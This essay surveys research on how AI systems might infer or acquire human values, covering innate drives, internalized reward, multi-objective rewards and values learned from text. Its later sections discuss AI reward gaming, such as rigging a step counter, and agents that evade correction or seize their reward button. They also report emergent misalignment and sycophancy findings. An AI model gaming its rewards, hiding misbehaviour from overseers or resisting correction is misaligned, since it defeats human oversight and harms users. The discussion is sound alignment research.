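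Some of these concepts lose their appeal when the original reward stops, and Sotala calls them instrumental. Those that keep their appeal are intrinsic values. Suppose Miriam took up running only to protect her health, and a pill now gives her the same protection. If running was still only a means, its value falls to zero. If she would miss it for its own sake, $r(\text{running})$ has become positive. De Font-Reaulx's formula can represent this new intrinsic value once it exists, but can't predict it from her concern for health.

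People can also keep a moral judgement when their reasons for it no longer apply. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt used a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that it was wrong, and may cite the risk of birth defects, which the story was written to exclude. If they objected only to the expected harm, they should stop objecting when it is removed. Sotala's account fits the reaction better, because the concept of incest itself carries a strong negative feeling.

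The reasons behind a value still matter in new situations. American law traditionally gave landowners control of the space above their land, up to an indefinite height. The aeroplane made this unworkable, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld Congress's decision to treat the airways as public. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because it took little from landowners and made air travel possible. A learner that knew the old rule but not its purpose couldn't have predicted the change.

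Sotala proposes that the learner estimate how much reward the person would get from living in a new situation, and how the person would then come to value it. The sources of reward could be fairly few. Sotala's list, which may be incomplete, includes food, pain, emotions and moral intuitions. But any concept a person has can become a value, so $r$ may not be short even if the sources are few. Sotala acknowledges that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

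### Seven systems shared with other mammals

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) look for the basic set of values in biology. They propose informally dividing human values into three parts: the values we share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they use the seven emotional systems listed by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

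Sarma and Hay argue that many of the attachments, fears and conflicts that drive people also appear in other mammals, and that the seven systems depend largely on older brain structures that mammals share. They conclude that an AI's initial model of human values may be much simpler than we might expect from modern society. The AI would then refine the model by observing people, and might need fewer examples because it had a better starting point.

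They don't claim that mammalian values are the same as human values, and one of their examples shows the difference. A household robot might work out that the family dog is nutritious and cook it. Knowing that people have a care system wouldn't prevent this unless the robot also knew that the family's care extended to the dog. Many people care for dogs and eat pigs, and on a farm the same animal may be both companion and food. Much of what people value depends on what their feelings are about, and the seven systems describe only kinds of feeling.

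So even if Sarma and Hay are right, the seven systems are a starting point for learning as a person develops, not a set of basic values from which a learner could compute the rest. Sarma and Hay suggest testing for what people share with other mammals by having a learner infer goals separately from videos of each and comparing the results. The comparison would depend on the learner's assumptions about how each species makes decisions.

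### False beliefs and conflicts

Suppose Miriam wrongly believes that the vaccine would raise her risk of flu from 30 to 40 percent. Vaccination is then worth −10 to her, so she refuses it. A learner assumes that she knows the true effect, a cut from 30 to 10 percent, and solves

$$-10 = V(\text{flu}) \times (0.10 - 0.30), \qquad \text{so} \qquad V(\text{flu}) = +50$$

It concludes that she would enjoy having flu. A learner that knew her beliefs could predict that she will refuse vaccination, and also that vaccination would be worth +20 to her if she knew the facts. The case of the mistaken smoker raised the same question of which figure the learner should act on.

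False beliefs can also make people's values seem more varied than they are. Two neighbours who argue about vaccines may dislike flu equally. Sarma and Hay make a similar point with two friends choosing a restaurant. One asks for Indian food because he wants spice, and the other asks for Italian because he wants noodles, so a Thai restaurant suits both. They suggest that many conflicts between cultures may be like this. Some surely are, but the solution works only when some option satisfies everyone.

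Basic values can conflict within one person too. Suppose Miriam thinks a motorcycle would raise her chance of an exciting year by 50 percentage points and her chance of a serious injury by 1 point. If the exciting year is worth 20 to her and the injury −500, the motorcycle is worth $10 - 5 = +5$. If the injury is worth −1,500, the motorcycle is worth $10 - 15 = -5$. She likes excitement and fears injury in both cases, so to predict whether she wants the motorcycle, a learner needs to know how much weight she gives each basic value as well as which ones she holds.

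Sometimes there may be no definite value to predict. Sotala notes that people often have contradictory intuitions, and that the order in which they think through two moral dilemmas may affect their conclusions about both. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's value for an outcome, $V(o)$, as how they would judge it if they encountered it. If that judgment depends on what they thought about beforehand, $V(o)$ isn't a single number.

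### How small could the basic set be?

Psychologists have proposed sets of values of very different sizes. *VALCON* (2026), a study of how consistently language models express values, describes two of the best-known sets, by Shalom Schwartz and Milton Rokeach.

| Proposal | Size of the set | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination theory | 3 | Universal needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness |
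| Panksepp and Biven | 7 | Emotional systems in mammals |
| Schwartz | 10 | Values shared across cultures, in a circle that shows which conflict |
| Rokeach | 36 | 18 goals, such as wisdom, and 18 ways of behaving, such as honesty |

These numbers count different things, so they can all be correct. A person could have seven emotional systems and three universal needs and still value hundreds of things for their own sake. Prediction depends on how many outcomes have their own $r$, and none of these lists measures that number.

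Prediction experiments provide more direct evidence, and their results differ for shared and individual values. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate 37 kinds of behaviour were in 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5 predicted the average ratings more accurately than any participant's own ratings did, and explained 89 percent of the variation. So statistical learning from text can predict much more than de Font-Reaulx expected, at least for norms that many people share. Some errors were still large, such as for reading in church, which the model rated 2.7 out of 9 and people rated 6.4.

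Predicting one person's attitudes is much harder. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave language models people's answers to more than 500 questions and asked them to predict the same people's responses in 19 new studies. Accuracy here is 100 percent minus the average error as a share of the scale:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
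|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| All 500 or so answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Random answers would have scored 62.9 percent. The extra answers helped the models tell people apart slightly better but hardly reduced the average error. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise reports that models given someone's writing or personality scores often stayed close to the population average. A low average error therefore doesn't show that a model has captured an individual.

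This is evidence that a large sample of someone's answers doesn't make the rest easy to predict. It is weaker evidence against de Font-Reaulx's argument, because the 500 questions covered topics such as personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, not what each person believed about the subjects of the new studies. The models also had to infer any connections between the earlier answers and the new questions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) makes these connections explicit by learning which earlier answers bear on a new question, in what context and in which direction. Such a connection can still be a correlation that doesn't reflect any belief about causes.

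A decisive experiment would change one belief and keep everything else the same. If researchers convinced Miriam that the vaccine cuts her risk only from 30 to 25 percent, its value to her should fall from 20 to 5. If they convinced her that it does nothing, its value should fall to zero, and any value left over would be what she places on vaccination itself or on effects the researchers had missed. Repeating this for many people and outcomes would show how often some value is left over. If this were rare, a few known values could predict most of the rest, but if it were common, a learner would have to discover many values one at a time.

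## Acquiring rich values from a few basic rewards

A newborn responds to a few basic rewards, such as milk, warmth and a parent's voice. Twenty years later the same person may care about honesty, jazz and contract law. If a machine could acquire values in a similar way, its designers would need to supply only the basic rewards, instead of finding out what people value one item at a time.

This hope combines three claims:

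1. People develop their values from a few innate drives.
2. An artificial learner could develop equally rich values from a few basic rewards.
3. Designers could find basic rewards that lead to the values they want.

People might develop rich values from a few basic rewards only because they also have bodies and childhoods, which machines lack. A machine might also develop rich values that nobody wanted it to have.

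### Innate drives

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out random and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify in advance. Some of these circuits produce innate drives that work much like a reward function, making pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes traces compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness to innate social drives.

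Social drives are hard to specify because genes can't refer to anything a person learns. Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute. You feel pleased, so some innate circuit must have responded. But your understanding of what Jun said is a learned pattern of activity in your cortex, with no label that a gene could refer to. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. A programmer who wanted a robot to enjoy being liked would face it too, because the robot wouldn't yet have a concept of being liked when the programmer wrote its reward function.

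Byrnes proposes that the brain solves the problem with four ingredients:

1. Crude innate detectors respond to simple sights and sounds, such as a scuttling shape, a face or a voice. They make mistakes, so a spider detector may also respond to a centipede.
2. A learning circuit finds out which thoughts go with each detector's response. Eventually the thought of a spider or a friend is enough to trigger the response.
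3. Attention controls what this circuit learns. When a spider interrupts a daydream about Taylor Swift, the brain drops the daydream first, so you learn to fear spiders and not Taylor Swift.
4. When you think of another person, your brain briefly stops attending to signals from your own body. The steering subsystem then treats any feeling in your cortex at that moment as the other person's.

With these in place, a simple rule could reward you whenever someone you like feels pleasure. Byrnes argues that the same rule makes people want others to like them. When a friend turns to you and looks pleased, they are usually thinking about you, so the rule rewards you most strongly when someone feels pleasure at the thought of you. A single circuit could therefore explain compassion, much status-seeking and much of people's willingness to follow norms.

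The second ingredient also means that a thought can be rewarding or unpleasant in itself. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) points out that if the brain penalised only the sight of a spider, you could avoid the penalty by closing your eyes. Pride works similarly on this account. Someone whose friends admire baggy jeans can enjoy wearing them when alone, because imagining the friends' approval produces a faint version of the reward.

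Byrnes is confident about this theory's division of the brain and its first two ingredients, partly because nearly all animals behave differently towards their own species, but he calls the specific social circuits speculative and oversimplified at best. The May 2026 version still has "a sketch" in its title. Researchers could test the theory by finding the brain's innate face detector and tracing its connections to look for cells that signal that the person is thinking of someone.

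It is also unclear whether there are only a few innate drives. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, praises Byrnes's division of the brain, but its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution probably built many highly specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

### Where reward comes from

A video game gives an agent its score directly. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield point out that animals get no such score from their environment. An animal experiences the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace and has to work out for itself how good these are. They call this the reward paradox.

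Innate drives resolve the paradox for hunger and tiredness. Juechems and Summerfield doubt that they can explain everything, because a hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian. They suggest that the brain stores setpoints, which are desired levels of things like food, water and warmth, and that reward is progress towards them. If $\delta_t$ is the distance from the setpoints at time $t$, then

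$$R_{t+1} = \delta_t - \delta_{t+1}$$

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its distance from the setpoints is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. A unit of water would reduce this to 4.24, for a reward of 0.76, and a unit of food would reduce it to 4.47, for a reward of 0.53, so the animal drinks. Once it lacks only the 3 units of food, another unit of water would take it past its setpoint and be slightly unpleasant, with a reward of −0.16.

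Adding up these rewards with a discount of $\gamma$ gives a return of

$$\delta_0 - (1-\gamma)\big(\delta_1 + \gamma\,\delta_2 + \gamma^2 \delta_3 + \dots\big)$$

The starting distance $\delta_0$ is fixed, so an animal that maximises its return keeps as close to its setpoints as it can.

Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also learn setpoints for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status. A student who has decided to become a lawyer then finds passing an exam rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal. There is some evidence that people aim for a certain level instead of as much as possible. In one study, taxi drivers tended to go home after earning a fixed amount, even when customers were plentiful. But people also eat dessert when they are full, and animals keep eating after experimenters have put food directly into their stomachs, so Juechems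 and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour.

Juechems and Summerfield explain rewards by goals, so explaining the goals by rewards would be circular. People are presumably born with setpoints for food and water, but not with a wish to become a lawyer. Basic needs might lead to simple goals, which require more complex ones, and friends and advertisers might suggest others. Juechems and Summerfield say they don't know how people set goals, and suspect the process is partly arbitrary. Their theory therefore describes how rich values could guide behaviour once a person has them, but doesn't show whether a few drives are enough to produce them.

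### How much comes from culture?

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, give culture a larger role. They accept that people couldn't acquire values without some innate motivation, but argue that much of what people value must be learned, because people differ so widely in what they find rewarding. Spicy food can cause physical pain in some places, while people elsewhere find food without spice bland. Some people put their families first, while others try to be impartial. Parents can encourage curiosity as a virtue or suppress it as a vice. Differences in people's physical surroundings are unlikely to explain all this variation. Even within one video game, some players want the highest score, some the fastest finish, and others to explore every corner.

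Byrnes's theory allows for this variety too. If people have an innate drive to win admiration, they will come to value whatever the people around them admire. Cultural differences are therefore evidence against drives that each specify a particular value, but not against a few general drives that produce different values depending on upbringing.

The two views would differ more over someone who lacks the usual social drives but grew up in an ordinary culture. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, describes sociopaths roughly this way and cites a case from Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, in which therapy meant to teach a man empathy seems only to have taught him to fake it. One story is weak evidence, but it suggests that culture can't instil concern for others unless a person has some innate drive to build on.

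### A carer who leaves

Children keep up much of their good behaviour after their parents stop praising them for it. This is puzzling if reward produced the behaviour, because a reinforcement learner normally drops a behaviour once the rewards stop. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose that children learn to predict their carers' praise and then reward themselves with the prediction. They tested this idea on simulated agents.

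The agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles and a green square, all in random places. It can turn or move forward, and each episode lasts 20 steps. Moving forward reduces its reward by 0.045. A carer gives the agent a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square, and the program then generates a new grid. The green square has no value apart from the carer's reward.

With the carer present, the agent learned to reach the square efficiently. In one version of the experiment the carer left after 6,000 episodes, and the agent's performance soon fell to zero because the trip now had a negative total reward. A trip with five forward steps earns $0.4 - 5 \times 0.045 = 0.175$ when the carer is present. Without the carer, the same trip earns $-0.225$, which is worse than the 0 earned by standing still.

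Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the agent a second neural network, which learned to predict the carer's reward from the situation and the agent's action. They call its prediction the internal reward, $R_i$. The agent maximises

$$U = R_e + P R_s + (1 - P) R_i$$

where $R_e$ is the cost of moving, $R_s$ is the carer's reward, and $P$ is 1 when the carer is present and 0 otherwise. When the carer left this agent, it carried on as well as one whose carer had stayed.

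The internal reward also let the agent keep learning without its carer. In another test, the agent trained for 6,000 episodes with its carer on grids with one obstacle, then for another 6,000 without the carer on grids with five. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then measured how much reward the carer would have given it on 100 new grids. The agent scored significantly higher than one that stopped learning when the carer left. Its score did not differ significantly from that of an agent that still had a carer, but ten runs of each may be too few to detect a small difference.

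A value can transfer to new situations before the skill to act on it does, because recognising a goal is easier than reaching it. To give the right reward, the network only has to recognise that a step ends on the green square, and adding obstacles doesn't change that task. The policy has to find a way around the obstacles, so it needs more training.

This works only if the internal reward is accurate. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent collected more and more internal reward after the carer left but reached the green square less often. It had learned to go round in loops that the network wrongly scored highly, another case of over-optimising a learned reward. Each doubling of the data cut the network's error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the benefit of one more piece of feedback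 is smaller than the burden of providing it.

In the last test, a second player's goal was to reach the green square, but a boulder blocked its way. The carer rewarded the agent only when the other player arrived, so the agent had to pick up the boulder and move it aside. The carer left after 2,400 episodes. An agent without the internal reward then stopped helping, while one with it kept helping in new layouts.

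These results show that a learner can keep a value after the original reward ends and can apply it in harder situations. They don't show values becoming richer, because the agent ended up valuing the same thing it was rewarded for. The helpful agent also may not have cared what the other player wanted. If the player had preferred to stay where it was, the training would not have taught the agent to leave the boulder alone.

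Real carers also give less precise feedback. A parent might praise the agent for moving the boulder because the agent's part in the task ends there. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner warn that the agent would learn to value moving boulders for its own sake. To avoid this, the agent would have to work out why the parent approved, which brings back the problem of inferring a reward from what people do.

### Is one number enough?

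*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues, 2021) argues that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise reward. In one example, an agent receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation.

The pebble agent would have rich abilities but only one basic value. It would value tools, helpers and the corporation as means to pebbles, much as Miriam valued vaccination as a means to avoiding flu. If the agent found a way to make pebbles without people, it would no longer have a reason to keep people around. So even if Silver and colleagues are right about intelligence, it doesn't follow that one basic reward would produce anything like human values.

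In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to using a scalar, or single number, as the reward. They recommend a vector with a separate number for each objective, partly because adding up objectives with fixed weights can make some good compromises impossible to choose.

Suppose one plan scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a compromise scores 4 for both. If the weight on speed is $w$ and the weight on safety is $1 - w$, the compromise's weighted score is always 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. No weights select the compromise, although it is the best choice for someone who judges a plan by its worst feature.

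This example counts against weighted sums but not against single numbers in general, since the lower of a plan's two scores is also a single number. Vamplew and colleagues do identify preferences that no single number can represent. For example, if speed and safety both vary continuously, no single number can represent a preference that ranks plans by safety and uses speed only to break ties.

A vector also makes it easier to adapt. A delivery robot that remembers only the returns of routes A, B and C, which are −7, −5 and −4, can't tell what to do if its owner starts to care less about flowers. A robot that keeps separate totals for minutes and flowerbeds can recalculate at once. If the flowerbed penalty drops from 5 to 1, route A's return becomes −3, and the robot should switch to it.

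Vamplew and colleagues add that animals don't seem to maximise any single quantity. Evolution selects for reproduction, but it has given each animal separate drives for food, water, company and sex. Dopamine mainly signals whether an outcome was better than expected, though it might look like a general reward signal. Some brain regions seem to compare different goods on a common scale, but the relative value of each good changes with the animal's needs, so food counts for more when the animal is hungry.

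Silver and colleagues had already replied to part of this by saying that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They also prefer a general method to one for special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that the scalar is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry.

Much of the disagreement is about where the objectives are combined, because an agent has to rank its options to act, and any ranking of a limited set of options can be written as one number per option. Once the objectives are combined, though, people can no longer see which trade-offs the agent is making. Vamplew and colleagues want people to be able to review and adjust these trade-offs, partly because the pebble collector resembles the AI that takes over the world to make paperclips in a famous thought experiment. They acknowledge that this wouldn't guarantee control of an AI far more intelligent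 than people. It also wouldn't help with a concern that isn't among the objectives.

### Letting people choose the signals

By 2025, Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, accepted that a single fixed reward signal didn't seem suitable for an AI that users could direct towards any goal. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* proposes using many signals and letting people's feedback determine how to combine them.

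People usually rate a chatbot's answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert may rate a cake recipe without baking the cake, so the AI can't discover a recipe that is better than the expert realises. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as whether someone who ate the cake enjoyed it. Other examples are heart rate, exam results, profits, energy use and the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

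A neural network would turn these signals into a reward suited to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the network accordingly. If the network simply gives each signal $s_i$ a weight $w_i$, the two levels are

$$\pi_w = \arg\max_\pi E_\pi\Big[\sum_i w_i\, s_i\Big], \qquad w^* = \arg\max_w F(\pi_w)$$

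where $F$ is the user's satisfaction. The agent learns mostly from the measured signals, which are plentiful, so it needs only a little feedback from the user.

Suppose a fitness assistant can choose among three plans:

| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Hours of sleep | Reward with equal weights | Reward with sleep weighted 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A walk every day | 9 | 8 | 17 | 49 |
| Walking half the night | 20 | 5 | 25 | 45 |
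| Fixing the step counter to a paint shaker | 60 | 8 | 68 | 100 |

If the assistant considers only the two walking plans and weights steps and sleep equally, it keeps the user up half the night. The user complains, the weight on sleep rises, and the assistant switches to a daily walk. This is how Silver and Sutton expect feedback to correct a bad reward. But an assistant that thinks of the paint shaker will prefer it whenever steps have any positive weight, because it produces the same amount of sleep and many more steps.

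The paint shaker comes from Byrnes's reply, where Byrnes argues that every reward function of this kind has such a flaw. A clever method for choosing among combinations of a hundred signals doesn't help if every combination leads a sufficiently capable agent to do something terrible.

Silver and Sutton could add the user's distress as another signal. They suggest that an agent could notice when it is upsetting people and change course, for example by stopping making paperclips before it has used up the Earth's resources. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for signs of happiness could produce more of those signs by pressuring people or altering their brains.

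Byrnes also argues that correction by trial and error eventually stops working. At present, developers can switch off a misbehaving agent, change its reward and try again. An agent that plans better would foresee this and treat it as an obstacle, so it could behave well until nobody was able to correct it.

Silver and Sutton don't guarantee perfect alignment. They say that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and they call for more research. But they expect that people could fix bad rewards gradually, much as people change the targets they set for each other when someone games them. They also expect real-world experiments, such as drug trials, to slow any rapid self-improvement by AI.

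The main question is whether mistakes will show up while people can still correct them. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, so today's mistakes can be corrected quickly. But rewarding users' approval had helped cause the sycophancy, which supports Byrnes's worry about using satisfaction as the final test.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers would have to solve the problem anyway, because an agent that games its rewards wouldn't be much use. Byrnes answered that a simple reward button would be enough for many profitable tasks. Someone could promise to press the button only after the agent had earned a billion dollars and they had checked that the money was real. The agent would work for the button-press without caring about its owner, and the arrangement would last until the agent could seize the button.

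*Reward Function Design* gives a more general reason why rewards based on visible behaviour may fail. A penalty for stealing is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for a theft and a penalty of 50 if it is caught. If it is caught half the time, stealing has an average return of −15, so it learns not to steal. If it gets good enough to be caught only 5 percent of the time, the average return is +7.5. Pride, by contrast, can deter a person from stealing even when nobody is watching, because the reward from pride depends on what the person is thinking. Byrnes therefore suggests that designers may need rewards that respond to an agent's thoughts, but doesn't yet know how to write one that would make an agent kind.

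Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, because some people are both very capable and kind, though there may be no practical one. Even if Byrnes's account of human drives is right, designers may not be able to copy them, or the copies may not have the same effects in a machine with a different body and upbringing.

### Values learned from text

Language models seem to be a counterexample, since a fairly small amount of training appears to give them a wide range of values. Byrnes attributes this to how they learn from text. An agent that sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but joins the queue only if it already wants some. A language model trained to predict text learns to produce whatever a person would write next. If people in the text respond kindly to bad news, the model will tend to respond kindly too, without being rewarded for it.

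On this view, later training mostly selects among ways of behaving that the model has already learned. An early experiment in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, a 2023 Anthropic paper, fits this view well. Kundu and colleagues trained chatbots using a language model's judgements of which answers best followed written principles. One version used a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models became harmless assistants and expressed no particular desire for power, even though the principle doesn't mention power. Longer lists of principles still gave finer control over specific kinds of harm.

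That principle is fewer than 30 characters long, too short to describe what is good for people. It works only because the model has already learned from text what "best" and "humanity" mean. The agent on the 5-by-5 grid had no such concepts and needed thousands of episodes to learn to value one green square.

Selection can also go wrong. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did. A model trained on examples in which users said they needed insecure code for a computer security class didn't show this broad misbehavior.

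The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the difference must come from what the examples implied about the assistant. A simplified calculation shows how this might work. Suppose the model can imitate either a helpful programmer or a saboteur, and starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the helpful one. If a saboteur is twice as likely to write each insecure example, ten examples multiply the odds of the saboteur by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and the two become about equally likely. If the user has asked for insecure code for a class, both would write it, so the odds don't change. Narrow training data could similarly bring out a whole character that the model had learned from text, although training a network isn't literally Bayesian updating.

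More recent work on Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggests that giving reasons can help good behaviour carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the test put the models in the dilemmas themselves. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did documents about the constitution in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

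All three experiments changed behaviour that the training hadn't directly covered, as we would expect if training selected among concepts the models already had. But they don't rule out that training can also create new values. The snapshots of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied became more sensitive to the grader during reinforcement learning. This could be a new tendency or a stronger version of one found in the training text, such as that of students who work for marks. A more direct test would be to remove every passage about fairness from a model's training text and then train the model with the same short principle. If it still learned to treat people fairly, the later training would have created the value.

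If selection explains most of the results, language models are weak evidence that a few rewards can produce rich values. The values would come mainly from what people have written, which is closer to Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's emphasis on culture. The strength of the evidence would also depend on how much of a model's behaviour still comes from imitation. Byrnes argued in July 2026 that imitation still matters more than reinforcement learning in these models, but that could change as developers use more reinforcement learning.

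Developers also can't yet predict how widely a model will apply what it learns in training. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model trained to be honest in certain conversations might learn to be honest everywhere or only in similar conversations. Both would fit its training equally well, just as reaching the coin and running to the right both fitted the CoinRun agent's training. Explaining to the model why honesty matters may help, because the reasons also apply outside those conversations.
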